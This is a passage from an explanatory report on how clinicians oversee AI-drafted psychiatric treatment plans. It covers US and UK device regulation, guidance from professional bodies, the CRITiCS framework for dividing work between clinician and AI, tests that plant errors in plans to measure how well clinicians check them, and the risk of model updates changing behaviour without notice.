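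The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding. The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the software's reasoning, but it doesn't require evidence that they do. Although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability, a product could meet all four criteria even if its users accept nearly everything it recommends.

### British device rules and professional advice

In Britain, software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device, according to NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), a guide from the organisation that represents NHS trusts. Manufacturers have to manage the risks, show that the benefits outweigh them, and keep monitoring the product once it is in use. How much outside scrutiny a device gets depends on its class:

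| Class | Risk | Who checks that it meets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | The manufacturer declares it |
| IIa and IIb | Intermediate | An independent approved body |
| III | Highest | An independent approved body |

Manufacturers must register devices in every class with the MHRA, and clinicians can report safety concerns through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS Providers expected the MHRA to publish a new framework for AI in 2026 and reports that mental health leaders want the regulator to make clear which products are approved and for what uses. NHS Providers also tells trusts to find out whether their staff know how much checking each tool needs.

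Medical device rules offer little protection when a GP pastes a patient's history into a general chatbot not sold for that purpose. Advice from professional bodies matters more there, but it is mostly general. In its 2023 advisory, *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) urges caution with untested technology in clinical settings. *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a report on the advisory, quotes its warning to clinicians to be "especially cautious" about using AI tools when making decisions. The APA states that the advisory isn't its formal position on AI.

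The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) calls for rules to stop automated systems from overriding clinical judgement or withholding needed care. It also calls for public money to educate clinicians about AI. In *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance* (2026), the Royal College of Psychiatrists promised joint guidance by September 2026 on software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The College acknowledged that little existing guidance is specific to mental health, learning disability and neurodivergence, and that such software may sometimes be clinically inappropriate. The software does not plan treatment, but an error in its notes can easily carry over into the plan.

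Many psychiatrists have little experience with AI. In the American Psychiatric Association's member survey, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), 40% had not used AI in their practice, 20% used it for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks. Only 18% felt very informed about it. In Kim, An and colleagues' *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), South Korean psychiatrists and residents said the most urgent priorities for introducing AI safely included education and supervision, along with governance, clinical validation and protection for patients in crisis.

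### The CRITiCS framework

In *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)*, Hider, Wright and Needle (2025) propose a way to divide mental health care work between a clinician and an AI system. They use "reach" to mean how much influence each has over a stage of the work.

| Stage | AI's reach | Clinician's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's own reasoning | High | Low |
| The database of clinical information it uses | High | Moderate |
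| Case formulation | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Treatment planning | Low | High |
| Carrying out the treatment | Low | High |

Under this framework, the AI may suggest treatments, but the clinician draws up the plan and agrees it with the patient. A GP who asks a chatbot for a complete plan and signs it reverses those roles. The AI is also meant to be a check on the clinician, who may miss things. For example, a model might find the one sentence in a ten-year record that mentions a previous overdose, and the clinician could then ask the patient about it.

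Hider and colleagues want AI systems to give confidence estimates, to discourage clinicians from trusting the systems too much. This would help only if the estimates were accurate, so that about nine in ten plans labelled "90% confident" were sound. Even then, clinicians might take little notice of them. Cusacovich and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining a system's reasoning didn't reliably prevent overreliance.

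The CRITiCS paper proposes a framework but does not test it. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much reach a clinician needs or how to measure it. A hospital could adopt the framework, record the clinician's reach in treatment planning as high, and still have doctors who approve each plan in 20 seconds.

### Cited sources and planted errors

Retrieval can supply citations that help clinicians check a recommendation faster. If a plan includes "start lithium" with a link to the relevant paragraph of NICE's guideline, a GP can see in a minute whether the advice fits the patient. The link should also show the guideline's edition. But citations help only with what the plan contains, so if it omits the lithium blood test, the GP has no citation to check.

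Omissions need a different safeguard. A clinician can write down the main steps before opening the AI's plan, then compare the two. The Kenyan tools worked roughly like this, since the officer entered notes before the model gave feedback on them. The comparison won't reveal a test missing from both, so a short fixed list of critical items is a useful addition.

A service could also test how well its clinicians check plans by planting errors in plans for fictional cases. Half the plans might be sound and the rest each contain one serious error, such as prescribing valproate without the required safeguards or failing to ask about suicide. The sound plans are needed because a clinician who rejected every plan would otherwise get a perfect score. Trainees could take the same test to show their supervisors which errors they still miss.

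The share of errors that clinicians catch matters as much as the model's own error rate. Suppose 5% of a model's plans contain a serious error and clinicians catch 60% of them. Then 2% of patients get a plan with a serious error. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2% of plans, but clinicians trust it so much that they catch none, the figure is still 2%. Clinicians may well become less careful as errors become rarer, because a GP who reads two plans a day from the better model would see a serious error only about once every five weeks.

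### Models that change without notice

A clinician who uses a model for months learns which errors it tends to make. She might find that it gets doses right but omits follow-up dates, and check its plans accordingly. If the developer then updates the model, it might include the dates but get doses wrong, while she would still be checking for missing dates.

A model often keeps the same name when it changes. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, but the trial used a release from May 2025 and the safety study took place in the summer of 2024. GPT-3.5's ratings of suicide risk in Levkovich and Elyoseph's test changed between March and May 2023. In the safety study, Agweyu and colleagues warn that developers often update commercial models and that any AI tool's performance can drift. They recommend continuous monitoring, much as regulators watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale, but question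 why developers would do this unless regulators required it.

Hospitals can ask the supplier for a version of the model that stays the same, record the version and date with each plan, and rerun the same set of vignettes before they accept an update. The set should include cases where a missed step could lead to a patient's death.

Keeping the model version fixed also has drawbacks. Its output won't reflect later guideline changes unless somebody supplies them, and the developer will eventually withdraw it. The hospital then has to test the replacement, and its clinicians have to learn a new set of habits.
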